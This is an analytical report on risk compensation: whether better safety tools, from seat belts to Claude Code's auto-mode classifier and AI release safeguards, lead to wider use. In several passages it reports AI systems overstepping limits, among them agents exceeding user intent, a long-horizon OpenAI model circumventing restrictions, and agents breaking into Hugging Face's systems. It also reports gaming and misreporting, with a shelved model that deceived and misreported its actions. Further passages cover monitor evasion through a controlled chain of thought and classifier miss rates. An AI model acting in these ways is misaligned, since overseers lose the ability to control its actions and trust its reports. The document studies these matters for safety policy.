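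The banks therefore seem to have offset part of their safety gain by lending more and holding smaller buffers, much as Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model predicts. Cebenoyan and Strahan concluded that better risk management would probably lead to more credit, not to a safer banking system. But the banks chose whether to trade loans, and those that already wanted to expand may have been the most eager to trade them. The study also doesn't show that the financial system as a whole became more dangerous.

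Credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults, let a bank reduce its risk on a loan without selling it. Hirtle (2009), in *Credit Derivatives and Bank Credit Supply*, found only limited evidence that banks lent more when they used more of these derivatives, and the increase was mostly in large loans to big companies.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, studied the effects of calm markets in 60 countries over about 200 years. The overall level of volatility did not predict crises, but unusually low volatility tended to come before a buildup of credit and then a banking crisis. This is the closest historical counterpart to the volatility paradox. But nobody made these markets calm on purpose, and optimism could have both kept prices steady and encouraged people to borrow.

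Barth, Hammond and Monin (2020), in *Leverage and Risk in Hedge Funds*, used confidential data on about 2,900 large funds that report to US regulators. They measured the riskiness of a fund's assets partly by market beta, which is roughly the percentage change in the assets' value when the whole market moves by 1%. An unleveraged fund held assets with an average beta of 0.662, while a fund with a leverage of 2 held assets with a beta of 0.331, so investors in both had the same exposure to the market (2 × 0.331 = 0.662).

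This looks like full compensation for one kind of risk, and across all the funds, total portfolio risk had almost no relationship with leverage. But the study compares funds with each other and doesn't show what a fund does when its assets become safer. Stable differences between funds explain more than 89% of the variation in leverage. Barth and colleagues suggest that funds that can't borrow freely buy riskier assets to reach the returns they want, while other funds borrow to buy safer ones. They warn that limits on leverage could therefore push some funds into riskier assets.

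They also note that the balance between borrowing and asset risk may not last in a crisis. If the apparently safe assets start to move more closely with the market, the most leveraged funds will suddenly carry more risk than the others. A fund that matched its borrowing to the riskiness of its assets in normal times could still have borrowed far too much.

### Why the response is hard to measure

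Maheshri and Winston argue that most research on car safety is badly suited to detecting compensation. In crash tests, seat belts reduce the risk of death by about 45%, but these tests don't show whether people drive faster when wearing a belt. Police records include real drivers, but only those who crashed. If a device halves the chance of dying in a crash but people who have it crash 20% more often, deaths fall by 40%. Data on crashes alone would still show a 50% reduction. The share of attacks that an AI classifier blocks has the same limitation, because it doesn't show whether the company started serving more people after installing the classifier.

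Self-selection can bias the results in either direction. Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy cars with airbags and ABS. Because these drivers were already more cautious, simply comparing them with other drivers would make compensation look smaller than it is. If ambitious banks are more likely to trade loans, comparing banks that trade loans with banks that don't will make compensation look larger than it is.

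Researchers also have to allow time for people to adjust their behaviour. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40%, presumably because people thought the roads had become more dangerous and drove more carefully. Building Speed notes that claims returned to normal after six weeks and deaths after two years. People may take even longer to respond to a safety measure whose effects they rarely see, and other policies are likely to change while researchers wait.

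### When people compensate most

The review of behavioral adaptation by the Flemish road safety center Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) includes a "compensation index" proposed by the safety researcher James Hedlund. The index is based on whether people notice a safety measure, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to behave differently and whether they are free to do so.

Whether people have a reason to change their behavior seems especially important. Taking more risks can help racing drivers win, and both NASCAR and Formula One drivers took more as their cars became safer. Most people who put on a seat belt still travel to the same place at about the same speed, and the state studies found little sign of compensation. Drivers notice their seat belts, so the visibility of a safety measure is not enough to cause compensation. These comparisons are only suggestive because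 racing differs from ordinary driving in many other ways.

Risk compensation also depends on who bears the losses. People who have never borne them may, like a judgment-proof developer, have little caution to relax. The response does more damage when a measure protects the decision-maker but not others. Peltzman's original study and the NASCAR results on spectators and pit crews show this pattern, though later seat belt studies suggest it is weak on ordinary roads.

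### How far drivers and banks resemble an AI company

An AI developer often has much to gain from wider deployment and considerable freedom to expand. It also tests its safety tools closely, so it is more likely than a driver to notice an improvement. By Hedlund's criteria, it should therefore respond more strongly to a safety improvement than a commuter does to a seat belt, provided that safety concerns were limiting its deployment.

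Drivers also can't expand their activity as much as developers can. Someone who feels safer may drive 5% faster, but can drive only one car at a time. A developer with enough chips and customers can run twenty times as many copies of a system. Drivers risk their own lives on every trip, which gives them a stronger reason for caution than an ordinary AI failure gives a developer.

Most of the road studies also provide little evidence on how much people drive. Anderson and colleagues, for example, measured deaths per mile, so they would have missed any increase in deaths that came only from more driving. Maheshri and Winston report that the US road fatality rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, or about 94% in all. Yet annual road deaths rose from about 12,000 in 1920 to about 33,000 in 2010 because Americans were driving so much more. Cheaper cars, higher incomes and better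 roads probably explain most of the increase in driving, but safer cars may also have contributed.

Banks are a closer match for AI developers because they compete with one another, assess their risks formally and can expand quickly. But banks can learn from decades of data on loan defaults, while AI developers have little experience of the rare disasters they most need to avoid, so developers' estimates of the remaining risk could be much further off.

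## Experiments and usage data on AI

Researchers have also begun to study how people weigh speed against safety when the technology is AI. Most of the data come from programmers who use AI agents, but one experiment asked people to play rival companies in a technology race.

### The AI race experiment

Two researchers recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished the task. Participants raced in pairs. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

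In each round, two players who both chose the safe option earned 1 point each, and two who both chose the unsafe option earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who got further won another 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each participant saw only one of these three levels.

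The last column below gives each player's expected earnings in a nine-round race if both always choose the unsafe option. If both always choose the safe option, each earns 59 points at every level of risk.

| Maximum risk | Participants analyzed | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both are always unsafe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 6.8 |

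Two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones at the lowest risk, but lose almost everything at the highest. Participants still chose the unsafe option more than half the time at 90% risk, just as often as at 60%. Their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

The 10% group did choose the unsafe option more often, but the researchers added it later, with a different mix of participants. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

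People who respond this little to risk should also respond little to reassurance. At face value, cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 10% raised unsafe choices by 13%, an elasticity of about 0.06. For a winner who chose the unsafe option at the average rate, the chance of a setback would fall from 51% to 6.4%. It would have fallen to 5.6% if behavior hadn't changed, so the extra unsafe choices cancel less than 2% of the reduction.

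However, the game left little room for compensation. Participants at the highest risk already chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, so even if everyone facing a lower risk had always chosen it, the elasticity would have been only 0.26. An AI company can increase its deployments twentyfold, which no participant could do. Participants also never learned that a risk had fallen, because each saw only one level. Those who took too many risks lost a few pounds of their own money and harmed nobody else.

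The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. A participant's odds of choosing the unsafe option roughly doubled after the opponent had chosen it. The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe one, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In simpler versions, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

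If people respond more to their rivals than to the risk, a safety tool could still matter indirectly. A developer that becomes less cautious after adopting it could lead others to become less cautious too, as in the formal race models, even if they have never used the tool.

### How much autonomy users grant

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. At first, its default was to ask permission before changing a file or running most commands, but users could approve everything automatically.

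Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work, which reflect the most ambitious uses, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds.

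Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they were still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but interruptions protect people only from mistakes they notice in time, and an agent can delete a database before the user finishes reading the command.

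On Anthropic's service for customers building their own agents with its models, people were involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Most of these actions carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures rely on Claude's classification of the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers had further checks elsewhere.

Nobody gave the experienced users a new safety tool, so these figures don't measure the response to one. Users may simply have become more skilled, or those who trusted the agent from the start may have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions. If users did come to trust the agent more, their experience justified only part of the increase. Someone who has run 750 sessions without a serious accident can be fairly confident that the accident rate is below about 1 in 250, but has learned almost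 nothing about whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Perceived risk can therefore keep falling while residual risk stays the same.

### When a classifier replaces human approval

Anthropic has since replaced much of this human approval with automated safeguards. It began with a sandbox, which limits the agent to certain folders and approved internet connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented the sandbox as a way to make the agent both more secure and more autonomous. The agent can run commands inside these limits without asking. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% and adds that "[a] tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

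The next step was "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, proceed unchecked. A fast filter checks the rest and flags suspicious actions, which the classifier then reasons about more carefully. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something dangerous.

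In early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

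Whether that is an improvement depends on how well people were catching dangerous commands. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test how much people miss, the company had an outside firm insert one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier caught 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts.

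The table applies the classifier's result in this test to three kinds of user. The figures for the careful reviewer are hypothetical.

| Who checked the agent before | Dangerous commands let through before | Let through by the classifier | Growth in use that would cancel the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 100% | 11% | 9.1-fold |
| Someone like the paid testers | 86% | 11% | 7.8-fold |
| A careful reviewer who catches 95% | 5% | 11% | No gain to cancel |

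A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, so many people were in the first group. For someone who reviews commands carefully, switching to the classifier more than doubles the risk per command, even if use doesn't grow. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Among business customers, people who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. If dangerous commands rose in proportion, harm would fall by 84% instead of 87% for a customer whose staff had been as inattentive as the testers. The implied elasticity is about 0.11, far below the break-even value of one.

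This estimate is rough. Anthropic did not assign auto mode at random, and the people who chose it may already have been increasing their output. The count also does not include changes in what people let the agent do, such as working overnight or on more sensitive systems. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own work was at risk.

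Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The comparison doesn't account for how often each mode led to a flagged session, so it can't show whether total harm fell.

Most of the change in oversight here is crowding out, because the classifier does work that people used to do. Only the additional output could be compensation, and part of that probably comes from convenience, since a programmer who no longer has to answer dozens of prompts gets more done even if they feel no safer.

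Anthropic's internal use of Claude is a clearer example of wider use following better safeguards. A year before it published its account of containment, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That access is now routine. The company says that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do has grown with the models' capabilities and access. It also says the models had become more useful, so keeping them restricted would have meant giving up more benefit. Better safety was therefore one reason for the wider access, but probably not the only one.

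### A company that doubled its output

Safety tools can also arrive after use has started to grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff reached the target in the tenth month, but colleagues' reviews didn't keep up.

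| | Before the order | End of the study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that no other person reviewed rose from about 2 per developer per month before the order to about 14 at the end, a sixfold increase, while the company's output per person only doubled. These figures are the number of pull requests multiplied by the share that no other person reviewed, which rose from 11% to 32%.

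Quality did not visibly suffer, as the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In He and colleagues' estimates, using AI increased each developer's pull requests by about 80% and their reversals by about 40%, so the rate of failure per change fell by about a fifth. The company's total number of failures would still have grown by more than 40%, because the number of active developers also rose.

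Reversals are an incomplete measure of harm because they count only mistakes that someone found and chose to undo, and people were now reading less of the code. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that there may be harms that the data did not show.

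This growth began with an order from management, not with reassurance, and output then rose as developers gained experience with AI tools. In the interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), too, a flood of pull requests seemed to lead teams to adopt AI review, not the other way round. A simple comparison of companies with and without automated review could therefore make the tool appear to have caused growth that came before it.

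Automated review may still have helped the growth continue. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments from a person took about 114 hours or more to complete, up from about 63 before the surge. He and colleagues found that the company kept up by sending more changes around this queue, not by reviewing them faster. If every change had still needed a careful human reader, the shortage of reviewers would have limited output. Automated review removed that limit, though nobody had necessarily concluded that the code was safer.

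Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents do much of the reviewing that does occur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of about 8 percentage points. But this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people may account for it.

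Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and spring 2026.

### How to test the effect of reassurance

None of these studies separates the effect of feeling safer from everything else that changed. The race experiment varied the risk but included no safety tool. Auto mode both reduced risk and removed interruptions. The software company was following an order.

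A controlled experiment could separate the effect of a safety classifier from the effect of believing in its protection. Researchers would give several hundred programmers the same agent for a few months, with no permission prompts. For a randomly chosen half, a classifier would silently check every action. Within each half, the researchers would tell a random selection of people that the classifier was protecting them and how much it had caught. The programmers would work on copies of real systems, so that trusting protection that wasn't there would cause no actual damage.

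Comparing people who knew they had the classifier with people who had it without knowing would show how much reassurance changes behavior. Including people who wrongly believed they had it would show how much harm an overrated tool can do. The researchers would need to record how many tasks each person delegated, how long the agent ran, what it could access, how closely the person checked its work, and the total damage across all tasks.

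The results would also depend on who loses money when damage occurs. Participants could earn money for finished work and lose some for damage to their own project. In another version, the damage would reduce a stranger's pay instead. If participants relaxed less in that version, they might have been less careful to begin with, as the example of the judgment-proof developer suggests.

The launch of auto mode created a possible natural experiment. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for individuals and small teams, while large companies at first had to opt in. Comparing the two groups before and after the change would not separate the effect of reassurance from the effects of convenience and price, since Anthropic also stopped charging many of the same users for the classifier that month. A simpler test would be to tell a random half of new users that the classifier caught 89% of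 dangerous commands, then compare how much access each half gives the agent.

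## Release decisions at AI companies

Users can hand work only to systems that developers have released. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly explained several of their release decisions. These explanations help show whether safety concerns limited deployment and whether better safety tools loosened those limits.

| Dates in 2026 | What the company limited | Stated reason | Tool or test involved | Change in scale |
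|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 9 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Existing safeguards were too weak for its hacking skills | New classifiers | From selected organizations to the public, as Claude Fable 5 |
| Before July 20 | Internal use of a long-running OpenAI model | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | A monitor of whole task sequences | From no access back to limited access |
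| August 7 to September 3 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | Stronger refusals, classifiers and monitoring | From internal use to paying customers |
| September 28 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | The tests themselves | No October release |
| Announced November 30 | New frontier models from Anthropic | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | The same classifiers | Some launches postponed |

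Like case reports in medicine, these examples can show that something happens but not how often. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, and they chose which decisions to explain.

### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, after a data leak revealed the model in March. The company considered Mythos too good at finding security flaws for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave cybersecurity professionals access first so they could strengthen their defenses. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic said at the time that wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

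Less than three months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available to vetted users. Fable's classifiers detect certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Those requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

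In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails." Developers rarely link a release to a safety tool so directly.

The deployment grew in every respect. Anyone willing to pay could now use a model more capable than any Anthropic had previously offered the public. Penn suggested letting it work on long projects, potentially overnight, and recommended that customers give it their most challenging work.

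Anthropic had other reasons to release Fable 5 in June. The model cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and the company had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week earlier. A product manager speaking on launch day also has an incentive to talk about safety rather than revenue. But Anthropic had said in April, before its safeguards were ready, that wider access depended on them, which makes Penn's account more credible.

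Penn told Axios that the classifiers were "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would divert some harmless requests. In early data, at least 95% of sessions used only Fable's own answers, and Anthropic expected to divert fewer harmless requests over time. It could do this without reducing protection by making the classifiers more accurate, but making them less strict would also let more dangerous requests through. Loosening the classifiers in this way would also be risk compensation, but it would not show up in a count of users or tasks.

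Governments also affected the scale of deployment. On September 3, the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

### A month of delay for Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through a similar process more quickly. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

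Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated Critical needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk but sets no numerical threshold, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a release followed better safeguards or a more lenient judgment.

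OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A small group of testers kept exclusive access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The safeguards had improved. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of those seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The share that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%, so attackers would have to make nearly five times as many attempts to get the same number of successes.

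But a successful jailbreak of Astra is more useful to an attacker. In tests by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. If each successful jailbreak did five times as much damage as one of the older model, expected harm would be slightly higher than before, even if the number of attempts stayed the same. The refusal test measured only what the model itself refused, so the classifiers around it may stop many of the remaining attacks.

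In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also describes a simulation it ran of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol did, so it would receive about as many flags as Sol if it did twice as many tasks. However, OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

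Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from behavior the monitors missed. If so, perceived risk has fallen more than residual risk. OpenAI points out that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated security restrictions less often overall.

### Suspended access inside OpenAI

A model can also do harm while only the developer's staff are using it. In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, and that tests designed for shorter tasks had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI then suspended access.

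The existing safeguards checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a plan whose steps each looked acceptable. OpenAI added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user reviews it. The company also built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

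Use of one OpenAI model stopped, then resumed after the company added a safety monitor. But OpenAI describes access as limited both before and after the pause, and it does not report that more people used the model or gave it more freedom than before. With the monitor, the risk from the model was probably lower than before the pause but higher than during it, when nobody was using the model.

OpenAI had used past failures to develop the safeguards, so the replays provide little evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. The company also reports no serious circumvention during the first several weeks of renewed use, but this is little evidence of how rare such failures are without the number of tasks the model performed.

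### Tests and classifiers that held models back

Safety tools have also led a developer to deploy less. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorized, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

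The evaluations raised perceived risk, so OpenAI deployed less. But the company gave up little by shelving this version, because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The case therefore does not show whether OpenAI would have held back a model it badly needed.

OpenAI has also paused training. In August, it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for deployment. The pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI kept a larger training run on hold until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place. From September 20 to October 1, it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI later explained that a research model had gained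 limited internet access.

These pauses delayed more capable models without taking anything away from existing customers, so they limited the scale of future deployments but not current ones.

During the second pause, OpenAI proposed a more permanent gate in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about the risks, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. Like a gate on release, the requirement would slow training when the evidence is weak and let it speed up once better monitors and tests made the case easier to write.

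Anthropic announced two delays in November. One was the pause on general release. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that the misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The company had also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June partly because it was confident in its classifiers, but by November doubts about the classifiers had led it to hold back other models. This reversal is the strongest evidence in the record that the quality of a safety tool can determine when a developer deploys.

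In the other delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it could wait longer if progress on safety and security was too slow. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted this. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models remained available. Anthropic could therefore sell more of them while it waited.

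Nolan reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to alignment, security and other safety work. This goes further than a pause because it leaves fewer people to build the next model once training resumes. It is also the opposite of crowding out, because it adds people to safety work.

Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. A better classifier would end the pause on general release, but it would not shorten a fixed waiting period.

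Anthropic could afford to wait. It had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Ortutay, and its share price rose after the announcement. A company with less money, or one further behind its rivals, might not have been able to wait as long.

### A commitment dropped without a new tool

AI companies can also become less cautious without any improvement in safety tools. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Competition, rather than new evidence that its models were safe, led the company to drop its commitment to pause on its own if necessary.

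Anthropic loosened its policy before it introduced the classifiers, but someone who didn't know the order might conclude that the classifiers had made the company less cautious. Competition could also have influenced the release of Fable 5, although Anthropic attributed the timing mainly to its guardrails.

But Anthropic kept holding models back after it dropped the commitment. It restricted Mythos two months later and paused other releases in the autumn. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. The limits on Mythos support that claim, though Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost because of them. Without a binding commitment, however, its restraint depends more on what its leaders decide each time.

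### What would have happened without the tools

In 2024, a commenter on Trammell's post doubted that developers were holding back releases to any meaningful degree. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both limiting the release of at least some models. A better safety tool could lead them to deploy more. Whether it would also increase total risk depends on what they would do without it.

Suppose a new model will be useful for a year before a better one replaces it. Public use causes one serious incident a week with a good classifier and ten a week with a weak one. A developer that has the good classifier from the start releases the model immediately, and 52 incidents follow. The table compares this with what might happen if the developer did not have the good classifier at the start.

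| What the developer would have done otherwise | Incidents in the year | Effect of having the good classifier from the start |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release immediately with the weak classifier | 520 | 468 fewer |
| Hold out for 8 weeks, then release with the weak classifier | 440 | 388 fewer |
| Wait 26 weeks for a good classifier | 26 | 26 more |
| Never release the model | 0 | 52 more |

If a developer withholds a model until its safeguards meet a set standard, a better classifier that allows the release will very likely increase total harm from public use of that model. Nobody can misuse a model that isn't available, and no classifier stops every attack. But if competition would eventually have forced the developer to release the model anyway, the better classifier prevents far more incidents than it causes.

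The companies' statements suggest that they would have waited for better safeguards, though Anthropic's policy change suggests that it would not have waited indefinitely. Most known delays lasted weeks or a few months, so better tools may mainly have sped up releases that would have happened anyway. Nobody outside the companies can tell which row of the table is closest to the truth, and the people who made the decisions may not know either.

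The table also leaves out benefits. While Mythos was available only to selected organizations, security professionals could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. A release after two months of repairs could therefore do less harm than an immediate one, even with the same classifier. If Anthropic had skipped the limited release because it had a better classifier, defenders would have lost this advantage.

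### Rivals, chips and revenue

Computing capacity limited deployment, as did safety. About a week after Astra's launch, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for the model was straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A better monitor could not have led OpenAI to accept more Pro subscribers at that point, because the company did not have enough chips to serve them.

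A monitor can even reduce use when chips are scarce. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's use of outside tools, such as running code, which it says takes significant computing power. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing power each task needs, roughly the figure OpenAI gave for monitoring its own research, a fixed supply of chips could handle only about 83% as many tasks as before (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83).

Competition gives developers a reason to release models. Semafor describes OpenAI as striving to regain the initiative, and OpenAI said that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 private, some of its customers would probably have moved to Astra in September. Total risk would then have depended on Astra's safety as well as on how many tasks Anthropic had declined. According to Siddiqui, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary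 pause with rival developers, and Amodei has called for laws that would slow the whole industry. Under either approach, a developer would lose less by holding back.

Revenue gives developers a reason to release a model as soon as they can defend the decision, so a safety tool and a commercial motive can both be necessary for a release. Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 private if it had lacked the classifiers, and it would have had much less reason to build them or release the model if it had no paying customers. Because the two work together, no calculation can neatly divide the resulting growth between them.

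The record is also incomplete. Companies have a reason to announce that they are delaying a model for safety, but they may say nothing when they decide a disappointing test result is good enough. Outside evaluators could help fill this gap. METR and two other organizations now have staff inside Anthropic with employee-like access to its models. If such evaluators could record a company's release plans before it saw the results of a safety test, outsiders could compare those plans with what the company did afterward.

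### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI, according to the news site CyberScoop (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The rise followed the public releases of Fable 5 and Astra, so it might seem to show that better safeguards led to more total harm.

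But the agency linked the attacks partly to cheap open models. Anyone can download such a model and run it without its developer's monitors or classifiers. Attacks with these models would have been possible even if Anthropic and OpenAI had released nothing. Such attacks may also have become more common because the classifiers on Fable 5 and Astra worked, so attackers turned to less capable models.

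The open models may depend partly on these releases. Other developers can improve their own models by training them on the answers of a more capable public model. Fable's classifiers are meant to block this practice, called distillation, but if some of it gets past them, a public release could contribute to attacks that don't use Anthropic's systems.

The agency also found that some attackers were using illegally resold access to AI models. If any of them used Fable 5 or Astra, their attacks would count as harm from those releases. To estimate that harm, researchers would need to know which model each attacker used, how much it helped, and whether the attacker could have done as well with an open model.

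The number of attacks doesn't measure damage either. According to the agency, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders can also use the new models to fix flaws, and the attacks this prevents are never counted.

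## Failures that safety tools miss and deployments share

A count of failures also doesn't show whether they happen at the same time. When many deployments depend on one model, a safety tool can make separate failures rare without changing the chance that all the deployments fail at once.

Suppose that in a given year, each of 1,000 deployments has a 1% chance of failing alone, and there is a 0.1% chance of a shared failure that strikes all of them. A tool then cuts the risk of failing alone by 90% but doesn't change the shared risk, and the number of deployments grows to 5,000.

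| | Before the tool | With the tool, after growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deployments | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected separate failures a year | 10 | 5 |
| Expected failures a year from a shared cause | 1 | 5 |
| Expected total | 11 | 10 |
| Simultaneous failures in the worst case | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Expected failures fall slightly, but the worst case becomes five times as large. Half of the expected failures now come from an event that happens about once in a thousand years. In almost all years, the developer runs five times as many deployments but sees about 5 failures instead of 10, so its incident record looks excellent.

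Those records could lead the developer to expand too far. If a tool removed 90% of all risk, deployments could grow tenfold before expected failures exceeded their original number. This tool cuts the total risk per deployment from 1.1% to 0.2%, which allows only 5.5-fold growth. At tenfold growth, the developer should expect 20 failures a year.

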